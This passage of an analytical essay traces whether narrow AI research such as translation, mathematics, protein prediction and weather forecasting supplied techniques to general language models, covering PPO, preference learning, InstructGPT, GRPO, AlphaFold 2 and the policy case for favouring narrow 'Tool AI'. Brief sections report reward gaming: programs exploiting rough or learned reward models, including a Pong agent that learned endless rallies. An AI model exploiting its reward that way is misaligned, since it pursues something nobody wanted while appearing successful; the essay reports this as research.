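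Tracing techniques further back changes other labels too. Byte-pair encoding began as a compression method and was later used for translation. SwiGLU comes from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), which built on gates that control how much of a signal passes through a layer. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces those gates to a 2017 network, and traces the early success of gating to the LSTM. Llama 3 uses SwiGLU, so it still uses an idea from the LSTM.

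Companies also tend to cite their own work. Barnett points out that DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 techniques listed for its model. Removing those five raises the clearly narrow share only from 8 to 10 per cent, so this bias affects the result less than the choice of weights does.

The catalogue leaves out closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which may use unpublished techniques. It also leaves out post-training, where a model learns to follow instructions and reason through problems. The 36 techniques therefore can't show whether narrow research contributed more or less in those areas.

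### The change around 2020

The narrow techniques are mostly old.

| Class | Before 2020 | 2020 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3 | 0 |
| Doubtful | 4 | 2 |
| General | 1 | 12 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 10 | 26 |

Narrow research produced 30 to 70 per cent of the techniques from before 2020 and at most 8 per cent of those since. The share from universities also fell, from 4 of the first 10 to 3 of the next 26. If the three clearly narrow papers were distributed at random among the 36, the chance of all three being among the ten earliest would be less than 2 per cent.

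Part of the change comes from what researchers test on. Huang and colleagues chose translation partly because plenty of translated text was available, which had made it "a benchmark task for any architecture used for NLP" (natural language processing). A researcher with a general idea about neural networks would naturally have tested it on translation in 2018, and would test it on a language model today. If RMSNorm were invented now, it might count as general even if its inventors had the same aims. The stated-task test therefore probably makes the earlier work look narrower than it was.

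Some later techniques also needed a large language model to exist first. *GQA* (2023) introduced a way to save memory when a model writes. It takes a trained Transformer, averages some of the tables that produce keys and values, and then trains the model a little longer so that it can adapt.

The growing amount of computation needed to develop techniques supports the same conclusion. Barnett found that it rose about 2.5-fold a year, leaving out techniques that needed almost no computation to test. The experiments behind byte-pair encoding took 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while those behind multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, took about 17,000 times as much. A university group working on translation could run the byte-pair encoding experiments but probably not the ones for multi-head latent attention.

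By 2019 ideas were already moving from general models to narrow ones. CCNet, a process for cleaning web pages to train language models, is the only clearly general technique on the list from before 2020. It removes duplicated passages, identifies the language and discards text that looks unlike Wikipedia. *CCMatrix* (2019) used the cleaned pages to find pairs of matching sentences for training translation programs.

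A delay in adoption could make the decline look steeper than it was. Warp specialization took ten years to reach DeepSeek-V3, so a narrow technique from 2022 might not appear in a leading model until the 2030s. Developers have also had years to replace the older techniques and have kept them, while the recent ones include refinements that may soon be dropped. Even so, narrow research probably supplies a much smaller share of new techniques now than it did in 2017. This smaller share matters for policy because restrictions can affect only future research. Developers can keep using existing techniques such as byte-pair encoding even if translation research is restricted.

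### Newer models

Developers' own reports allow a rough comparison with 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that keeps the Transformer, V3's multi-word prediction and nearly the same mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word. Its main additions are two compressed forms of attention, a new kind of residual connection and a different method for adjusting parameters. With a million word-pieces of text to consider, the larger V4 model uses 27 per cent of the computation that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed for each new word-piece.

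The new residual connections still build on work in image recognition, but they carry several copies of the signal past each layer instead of one, and mix the copies. Earlier versions often became unstable during training. DeepSeek prevents this by making every row and column of the mixing table add up to 1, so that repeated mixing cannot amplify the signal. To do this, it rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times, using a procedure that mathematicians published in the 1960s.

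Newer models are dropping some older techniques. DeepSeek-V4 uses a method called Muon to adjust its parameters, which the Chinese company Moonshot had already adopted for the model described in *Kimi K2* (2025). *Muon-LoGo* (2026) cites a 2024 blog post as the source of Muon, so a study of published papers alone could miss its origin. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek also stopped using Adam, an older method of adjusting parameters, on the tables that turn word-pieces into numbers, because Adam needed more memory and performed worse.

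Moonshot's next model, K3, has two further changes to how information moves through the network, which the company's model team calls Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals (Kimi, 2026). The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3 also has no position embeddings, which would make rotary embedding another doubtful technique that a leading model has dropped. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it replaced the attention in 24 of the model's 93 layers with a design from DeepSeek, which also develops general models. None of these recent additions appears to have started with a narrow task.

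DeepSeek still trains narrow models, but as a step toward a general one. After pre-training V4, it trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

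## Reinforcement learning from games to mathematics to general reasoning

DeepSeek's specialist models belong to post-training, the stage that Barnett's list leaves out. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, whose history differs from that of translation. Researchers tested several of the main reinforcement learning techniques on narrow problems, in video games and simulated robotics, but they worked for laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind that openly aimed to build general AI.

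In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its parameters so that actions leading to high rewards become more likely. In a video game, the actions are moves and the reward is points. When a language model learns this way, each action is choosing the next word or part of a word, and the reward usually comes only after the answer is finished. The program's way of choosing actions is called its policy. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected, so scoring 10 points when the program expected 8 gives an advantage of 2.

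### Robots and Atari games

A program can learn faster if it uses each batch of experience several times, but in 2017 this often changed the policy so much that performance collapsed. An existing method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), prevented the collapse but was complicated. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced it with a simple limit. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the action's advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) maximises the average of

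min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" keeps r between the two limits. The best value of ε in their tests was 0.2. If A is 1, raising r from 1 to 1.2 raises the result from 1 to 1.2, but raising r further adds nothing, so the program has no reason to change more on that batch. If A is −1 and r has risen to 1.5, the policy has become more likely to take a bad action. The formula then uses −1.5 rather than the clipped −1.2, so the full penalty remains.

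Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI tried PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82. Without any limit on how much each update could change the robot's behaviour, the average was −0.39, because one robot ended up much worse than random. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned fastest in 30, but a more complicated method had the best final score in 28, against PPO's 19. PPO appealed mainly because it was simple and worked on many problems without much adjustment.

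Both sets of tests came from earlier work. The simulated robots ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator built for control engineering, so research on controlling machines provided a test environment, much as translation contests did. The Atari collection's creators had called it "an evaluation platform for general agents". They used games to test general learning methods, so the choice of games is weak evidence that their research had a narrow aim.

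A month before the PPO paper, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind addressed the problem of where rewards come from in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). An Atari game's score can serve as the reward, but a robot cleaning a table has no such score, and a program given a rough substitute may earn a high reward by doing something nobody wanted. The paper linked this problem to concerns about AI systems whose objectives conflict with human values.

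Their solution was to show people two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and ask which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. If it gives the clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the predicted rewards for two clips are 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a person will prefer the first. The formula follows a statistical model published in 1952 and resembles the rating system for chess players. The program trains to maximise the predicted reward while people continue to judge new clips.

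With 700 human comparisons per task, training on a reward model learned from those comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward in simulated robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues also used the method to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, with 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the method did as well as ordinary training on some games but never got past the first level of Q*bert. People also had to keep giving feedback during training, because when the reward model used only early clips, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

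Other researchers had already trained programs from human ratings and rankings. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this and described their main contribution as making the approach work with deep networks on much harder tasks. Instead of PPO, they used TRPO for the robots and another existing method for Atari, so learning from preferences didn't depend on any one way of updating the policy.

### Making language models follow instructions

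*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) supplemented the comparisons with recordings of people playing. OpenAI researchers then used preferences to train language models for specific tasks, including summarising text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combined demonstrations, preferences and PPO to produce InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could follow a wide range of instructions.

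OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which the contractors had also written, and trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. For another 33,000 prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers, contractors ranked several answers from the models, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. It then used PPO to train the language model to earn a high predicted reward on 31,000 prompts.

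People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. PPO training for the full-sized model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Pre-training GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so PPO added less than 2 per cent. These results fit the very large gain in instruction-following that Davidson and colleagues estimated for such training.

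InstructGPT scored worse than GPT-3 on some narrow tasks, including translation from French to English. Mixing more pre-training text into its training reduced these drops, but it still translated worse than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, with instructions attached. People preferred InstructGPT to a baseline model that had only imitated the contractors' answers 73 per cent of the time, but preferred the models trained on the public collections to that baseline only 27 and 30 per cent of the time. The public collections, which came from narrow language research, were therefore a poor substitute for examples of what users wanted.

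Narrow research still influenced InstructGPT's training method. Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, say earlier work on learning from preferences drew on studies that used human feedback to improve translation, dialogue and story writing. Nobody has measured how much these studies contributed, but they predate InstructGPT and addressed much narrower tasks.

### From mathematics to general reasoning

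PPO calculates an advantage using an estimate of the expected reward, which usually comes from another network called a critic. With language models, the critic is often about as large as the model itself, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It also has to estimate the reward from unfinished answers, even though the reward depends on the final result.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed the critic. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares them with each other. If answer i receives reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

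Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 means correct. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every word-piece in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and training updates the model using PPO's clipped formula. If only one of the four answers were correct, its advantage would be 1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the group gives no information about which answer to prefer.

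Shao and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, called their system a "domain-specific language model". They started with a model for programming and trained it further on data that was mostly mathematical web pages, followed by worked solutions. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised its score on a test of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. Its score on a Chinese school mathematics test also rose, from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent, although the reinforcement learning used only English questions.

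DeepSeek used GRPO a year later for what *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calls "general reasoning". The first version, R1-Zero, started from the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3. For each question it produced 16 answers, and a program checked whether each was correct and in the right format. The DeepSeek team avoided using a reward model for reasoning problems because a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

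R1-Zero was still weak at writing and open-ended questions. To produce the full R1, the team added examples of readable reasoning and ordinary writing, then used reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model learned from preferences, like Christiano's, but another language model made the comparisons. R1 scored 87.6 on AlpacaEval, a test of open conversation, up from R1-Zero's 24.7, but its score on the mathematics competition rose only from 77.9 to 79.8.

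R1 was also trained on a much broader range of questions than DeepSeekMath. For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek collected about 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, along with 66,000 general prompts. DeepSeek extended GRPO from mathematics to other subjects, but still had to collect questions and rewards for them.

GRPO probably made only a modest difference. The DeepSeek team found that PPO did much worse than GRPO on mathematics with one of PPO's parameters at its usual setting, but came close after careful tuning. Without GRPO, developers could probably have trained reasoning models with PPO, though they would have needed more memory and more experiments to find good settings.

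### Whether skill at mathematics transfers

Mathematics could also contribute to general AI if a model trained on it became better at other things. Shao and colleagues found some evidence for this before they used reinforcement learning. After mathematical training, their model scored 54.9 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 49.1 for the finished programming model. Its score on one coding test stayed at 52.6, the same as the earlier version of the programming model they had started from, while the finished version scored 60.4. The higher knowledge score is hard to credit to mathematics alone, since 10 per cent of the training text was ordinary language.

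In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a general model from Alibaba, only on mathematics questions. They trained one copy with GRPO, rewarding correct answers, and another with supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated a larger model's worked solutions. Each figure below is an average of four tests.

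| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Less reasoning-heavy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |

The paper reports a score of 60.0 on other reasoning for the model trained with reinforcement learning, but the model's four scores in that category average 51.0. Most of the gain in that category came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. A jump that large could partly reflect learning how to present an answer. The rise in coding from 29.7 to 40.6 is better evidence that skill transferred, because supervised fine-tuning on the same questions lowered the coding score to 21.9.

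The last column covers tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, where the difference between the methods was largest. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 20 existing models. They also found that reinforcement learning changed a model's internal activity and choice of words less than supervised fine-tuning did, which may explain why it preserved more of the original skills. Transfer therefore depends on the training method as well as the subject.

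How well training transfers also depends on the skill being tested. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen models separately on 3,000 examples from each of six subjects. Mathematics, coding and science improved after training on other subjects. Logic puzzles, predicting what a program would do, and questions about tables improved much only after training on those tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the first three subjects are common in pre-training text, so almost any reinforcement learning can bring out what the model already knows. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller Qwen model. The model's mathematics improved after training on any of four subjects, but its logic and puzzle scores barely changed without direct practice.

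*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also finds that training on mathematics can help with other subjects, but its results differ on whether training on other subjects helps with mathematics. It calculates statistical bounds on accuracy for every pairing of four subjects. Training on mathematics improved all the others, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning, but training on the others did not reliably improve mathematics. Training on database queries transferred least well to mathematics.

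Some experiments found much less benefit. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), models trained only on mathematics kept more of their other skills with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, but made only limited gains outside mathematics. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) tested several kinds of reinforcement learning on two small Qwen models and found that coding and general reasoning held steady or improved slightly.

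The way a model practises also affects how well it does on other tasks. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on mathematical proofs with textbook material. Models that received fixed passages did worse than the original model on a test of searching for information. Models that learned to study the material for themselves improved on some other tasks but not all, gaining 4.5 points in reasoning with specialist knowledge.

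One possible explanation is that a general approach to problems transfers more easily than the ability to carry it out. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) trained two models on artificial reasoning tasks and tested them on mathematics without further training. The model that was better at recognising a problem's structure outperformed the one that was better at long mechanical calculations on five of the six tests. The paper concludes that strategies can transfer but that carrying them out still requires practice in the subject.

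These experiments don't show that mathematics is especially good training for general ability. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train versions of another small Qwen model, each on 5,000 prompts of one kind. One version solved mathematics problems and was rewarded for correct answers. Another answered open-ended requests, and a model trained on human preferences determined its reward.

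| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Open-ended requests | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on open-ended requests (third row) improved coding almost as much as training on mathematics did (second row), where the gain was 24 points. It also improved mathematics nearly as much. Mathematical training had a clearer advantage only on the hardest competition problems, where the model trained on mathematics scored 14.3 and the one trained on open-ended requests scored 11.7. Without training on mathematics, developers could have obtained most of its wider benefit from general prompts, and would have had a better conversational model as well.

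Yin and colleagues also found that about 1,000 prompts produced most of the gain in mathematics and coding. That is too few to teach much new knowledge, so the training probably brought out abilities the model had already gained from pre-training. Most of these experiments used Qwen models, and all started from models that already had broad knowledge. The results suggest that narrow training can improve a general model, but not that a model built for mathematics from the start would become general.

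### What these researchers were aiming at

The tests of aim give very different results for the main steps from PPO to R1.

| Step | Stated task | Institution | Ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Narrow: robots and games | General AI | A learning method for many problems |
| Learning from preferences | Narrow: robots and games | General AI | Making AI pursue what people want |
| InstructGPT | General: following varied instructions | General AI | Making AI pursue what people want |
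| GRPO | Narrow: mathematics | General AI | Mainly better mathematical reasoning |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General: reasoning and conversation | General AI | General reasoning |

Three of the five steps had a narrow stated task, but none came from an institution with narrow aims. Only Shao and colleagues, who developed GRPO, had a mainly narrow ambition, though they also wanted to understand reinforcement learning for language models more generally.

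The two steps with safety aims are harder to classify. Christiano and colleagues wanted people to be able to control powerful AI, and Ouyang and colleagues wanted methods that would work for future systems. Both groups had general AI in mind, but neither gave building it as the purpose of the work. Whether their research was aimed at general AI therefore depends on whether we count all work meant for general AI, including work to control it, or only work to build it. The research also made general models much more useful, which is why some people worry that safety research speeds up AI.

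Relying on the stated task could therefore mislead a regulator. A rule that permitted research on games, robots and mathematics would have allowed the work behind PPO, learning from preferences and GRPO, even though all three came from laboratories trying to build general AI.

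## Scientific and industry models that borrowed more than they gave

This history includes the Transformer, byte-pair encoding and GRPO because developers of general models adopted them. Most narrow papers produce nothing that those developers adopt. As with the medical studies that worked backwards from successes, a list of adopted techniques can't show how likely an average narrow project is to produce one.

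Figures given earlier allow a very rough estimate. Of the roughly 77,000 language papers in Wahle and colleagues' archive, only two, or about one in 38,000, introduced clearly narrow techniques on Barnett's list (byte-pair encoding and SentencePiece). The real rate is probably higher, because Barnett covered only pre-training and only direct borrowing. Even if it were 100 times higher, only about one paper in 400 would have contributed. The total contribution could still be large, as with basic research in medicine, because a few papers matter a great deal.

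Famous applied models are a useful check because developers of general models knew about them and would probably have tried any technique with obvious uses in a language model. But they are also a hand-picked group, chosen here because they had little visible effect on general AI, so they can't provide an average either.

### What AlphaFold 2 borrowed

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which helps explain what the protein does. Measuring that shape can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In CASP, a contest held every two years, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 for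 the next-best entry.

Earlier neural networks for predicting protein structure borrowed from image recognition, treating a table of distances between amino acids as an image. AlphaFold 2 borrowed attention, which came from machine translation. It also borrowed BERT's training method, but where BERT fills in missing words, AlphaFold 2 fills in missing amino acids in a table of related proteins, one per row.

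Attention across that whole table would take a lot of computation, so AlphaFold 2 uses axial attention, a technique from image research that works along one row or column at a time. A table of 100 proteins, each 300 amino acids long, has 30,000 entries. Comparing every entry with every other would take 900 million comparisons, while working along the rows and then the columns takes 12 million.

Jumper and colleagues also used a training method similar to one from image classification. They had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 sequences and kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores. They then trained a new network from scratch, using those predictions for three-quarters of its examples and structures measured in laboratories for the rest.

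### What was new in AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2's most distinctive new parts deal with geometry. If amino acid *i* is 5 ångströms from *k*, and *k* is 4 from *j*, then *i* and *j* can't be more than 9 apart. The program keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and its "triangle updates" revise the entry for *i* and *j* using the entries that link each of them to *k*, for every possible *k*. *Match and Correct* (2026) points out that nobody seems to have tested directly whether the table ends up satisfying such constraints, although researchers regard the updates as key to the program's accuracy.

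Another new part, invariant point attention, adds points in space to the usual queries, keys and values so that rotating the whole protein doesn't change the result. The training objective, also new, lines up the predicted and true structures on each amino acid in turn and measures how far the predicted atoms are from their true positions.

None of these parts is among Barnett's 36 techniques or the additions to DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 described earlier. This is unsurprising, because words in a sentence have no distances to keep consistent, and triangle updates would take far too much computation on long texts. They process every group of three items, about 57 million groups for a protein of 384 amino acids and 10¹⁵ for a text of 100,000 word-pieces. DeepMind did reuse them, but in AlphaFold 3, which also predicts the structures of molecules.

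One part of AlphaFold 2 does resemble something in recent language models. *Efficient AlphaFold2 Training using Parallel Evoformer and Branch Parallelism* (2022) describes its attention as "gated". A gate multiplies the output of attention by numbers between 0 and 1:

Y = A × σ(XW)

Here A is the output of attention, X is the input to the layer, W is a table of learned parameters, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Attention weights must add up to 1, so ordinary attention must assign weight even when no earlier word is useful. Language models often put it on the first word. A gate lets the model reduce the output instead.

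In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 versions of this idea. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the best gate cut the share of attention going to the first word-piece from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 6.03 to 5.76. In *gated attention*, Raschka finds such gates in several general models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

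The evidence suggests that this wasn't a contribution from protein research. Qiu and colleagues don't cite AlphaFold. They trace gating back to the LSTM and name *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) as the work closest to their own. That paper doesn't cite AlphaFold either, and it introduced gates for a different reason, to help models stay accurate when they store numbers in only eight bits. Somebody may have seen the gate in AlphaFold's public code and not said so, but more likely, protein and language researchers separately took an old idea and put it in the same place.

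AlphaFold 2 also counts as narrow only if judged by its stated task. Under the institutional test, it counts as general AI research that helped biology, because DeepMind developed it.

### Weather and finance

Machine-learned weather forecasting has a similar history. Huawei's Pangu-Weather, published in 2023, is a Transformer adapted from one designed for image recognition and trained on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. One change, which is of no use in a language model, made how the network represents position depend on latitude and height, because a grid square covers less ground near the poles than at the equator.

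The other main idea in Pangu-Weather was to forecast in fewer steps. Errors build up each time a forecast becomes the input for the next one, so Huawei trained separate networks to forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. A forecast for 56 hours ahead then takes five steps (24 + 24 + 6 + 1 + 1) instead of 56. The method is not obviously limited to weather, but no leading general model is known to have adopted it.

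BloombergGPT contributed even less to general AI, because nearly everything in it except the data came from general language models. Bloomberg, a financial information company, built it in 2023 as a decoder-only Transformer with 50 billion parameters. The company assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text, and kept the financial text private.

OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before Bloomberg announced its model. Later that year, researchers at J.P. Morgan and Queen's University in Canada compared GPT-4 with Bloomberg's published scores on financial tests, and GPT-4 did better on most of them. The comparison suggests how quickly a general model can overtake a specialised one built from the same ideas. It doesn't show that financial data was useless, since OpenAI almost certainly used far more computation.

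### Methods that spread to other fields

The fluid-flow technique that Rolnick and colleagues offer as a success of applied research is the Fourier neural operator. It treats a quantity that varies over space, such as the speed of a fluid, as a sum of waves. A layer of the network computes

v′ = σ(Wv + F⁻¹(R · F(v)))

F splits the input v into waves, R is a learned table that changes the strength of the longer waves, and F⁻¹ adds them back together. Wv is an ordinary adjustment at each point, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Because R applies to waves rather than to points on a particular grid, researchers can train the network on a coarse grid and use it on a finer one. Climate and materials researchers borrowed the method, and Nvidia built a version of it into FourCastNet, a weather model.

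All of these are applied fields, though, and they are similar in that each involves quantities that vary smoothly over space. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that real problems may share more structure with each other than with the artificial tests that methods-driven researchers use. If they are right, applied methods should be reused mostly in other applications. Such reuse makes applied research more valuable to science, but it is weak evidence that the research contributes to general AI.

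Their other example, iNaturalist, came closer. It began as a by-product of work on identifying species in photographs and became a popular test for learning rare categories. Overall accuracy can hide failure on rare categories. Suppose 10 of 100 species account for 90 per cent of the photographs. A program that always recognises those 10 and never the others is right on 90 per cent of the photographs but has learned only a tenth of the species.

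General models also struggle with rare categories, since most facts appear in very few documents. So iNaturalist influenced general research on methods, while Fourier neural operators mostly did not. But we have no example of a method developed on iNaturalist ending up in a leading general model.

### General models in specialist fields

By late 2026, general models were moving into the fields that had borrowed from them. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models could design proteins using only reasoning and code. In tests of small proteins designed to bind to five chosen targets, some worked for each target.

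Success rates varied a lot by target. The Japanese site oaoage reports in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) that 35 of the 322 protein designs tested, or 10.9 per cent, bound to the intended target. Eighteen of the 35 were for a single target, and another target had only one success.

GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The 10.9 per cent is therefore the combined result of GPT-6.2 and the specialised models. It is lower than the 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, although the two experiments used different sets of targets.

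The general models did better on other tasks. Researchers at OpenAI's partner Onava tested 182 redesigned sequences for the binding loops of small antibodies, and 70 per cent of them bound. In a computer test of building a protein around a required fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time, against 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same test.

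The GPT-6 models were weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, which AlphaFold 2 was built to do. The geometric parts that general models never adopted may therefore still be useful for that task. General methods aren't always best for other tasks either. Rolnick and colleagues note that for many problems with satellite data, a random forest, a fairly simple method that combines many decision trees, works better than a Transformer designed for images.

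### Data and tests

If applied fields now supply few techniques, their main contribution could be data and tests. AlphaFold 2 depended on both. Jumper and colleagues trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that biologists had measured over decades. Removing two of its large collections of genetic sequences lowered its accuracy by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale. CASP tests programs on structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, so no program can have been trained on the answers.

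Developers of general models could use more tests whose answers a model can't have memorised. OpenAI warned that memorised answers may have affected some of its protein results. Any public test carries this risk when a model was trained on much of the internet. A laboratory experiment on a newly designed protein avoids the problem but takes far longer than marking a multiple-choice exam.

Specialist tests are now part of how people judge general models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes checks for abilities that could be misused in biology. OpenAI's model beat every model SecureBio had tested before on three of its four knowledge tests, and did well at reproducing published biological AI tools. But such tests measure a finished model, so they contribute to progress only if developers use the results to decide what to improve next, and SecureBio's tests were meant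 to find dangers.

The evidence on data is just as indirect. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a model trained on protein sequences and information about their evolution and function. Larger versions trained on more data improved predictably, as language models do. This shows that the same training methods can work on biological data, but the result was another specialised model, and OpenAI did not report that the data made its general models better at other tasks.

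DeepSeek-R1 is a better example because it is a general model, and more than a quarter of the reasoning questions in its reinforcement learning came from science. But training on other subjects also improved science scores in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so R1 might have done nearly as well without the science questions.

Specialist data is probably most useful for this kind of training, which can benefit greatly from a modest number of questions with reliable answers. The Protein Data Bank's roughly 100,000 distinct proteins are a tiny collection compared with the text of the web, but each has a measured structure that a program can check an answer against. A developer could measure how much such data contributes by training two copies of a general model, leaving one field's data out of one copy, and comparing them on every other subject. Patel and Han's experiment doesn't measure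 this, because it compared whole collections of text rather than the contributions of particular fields.

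## Favouring narrow AI over general AI as a strategy

AI research on weather forecasting and protein modelling seems to have contributed little to general AI. That makes such fields attractive to people who fear general AI but still want the benefits of AI. If more money and talent went into them, society might get better forecasts and medicines while general AI arrived more slowly. Whether this would work depends on how much narrow research helps general AI and on where the extra money and talent come from.

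### Changing the order of inventions

The strategy grew out of an older idea about dangerous technologies in general. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, because many governments act independently and no ban is completely effective. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and protective equipment while delaying biological weapons. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* explains that Bostrom offered the idea as an alternative to slowing all technology, since technology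 can lower risks as well as raise them.

In the same paper, Bostrom favoured developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) early, so he did not use the idea against general AI. He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that it could help with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanomachines. Developing nanotechnology first, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer. The principle can therefore support either hurrying or delaying general AI, depending on which risks someone considers largest.

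In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders. They suggest delaying technologies that increase a risk and favouring safety technologies, defensive technologies such as vaccines against biological weapons, and substitutes such as solar power for coal. This advice depends on funders being able to foresee what a technology will do and to speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), makes the same argument under a new name.

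Substituting narrow AI for general AI differs from substituting solar power for coal because progress in narrow AI can also advance general AI. Better translation programs led to better general models, whereas a better solar panel does nothing to improve a coal-fired power station. Solar power also reduces emissions only if it replaces coal instead of adding to the total energy supply, and the strategy likewise works only if narrow AI replaces general AI instead of adding to it.

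### Tool AI

*Keep The Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes prohibiting AI systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. Aguirre calls what remains Tool AI. Examples include DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which is capable but narrow, and a small language model, which is general but neither very capable nor autonomous. The proposal would still allow systems with two of the three properties, but with much more effort to manage their risks.

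In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that society might lose surprisingly little by favouring narrow AI, because scientists with good tools could speed up physics and medicine themselves. He concedes that some cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He defends accepting the delay because people can still build general AI later, once they know how to do so safely, but may be unable to undo a disaster. Tool AI would bring dangers too, including help with chemical weapons, mass manipulation and large job losses, so slower progress toward general AI would not by itself make AI safe.

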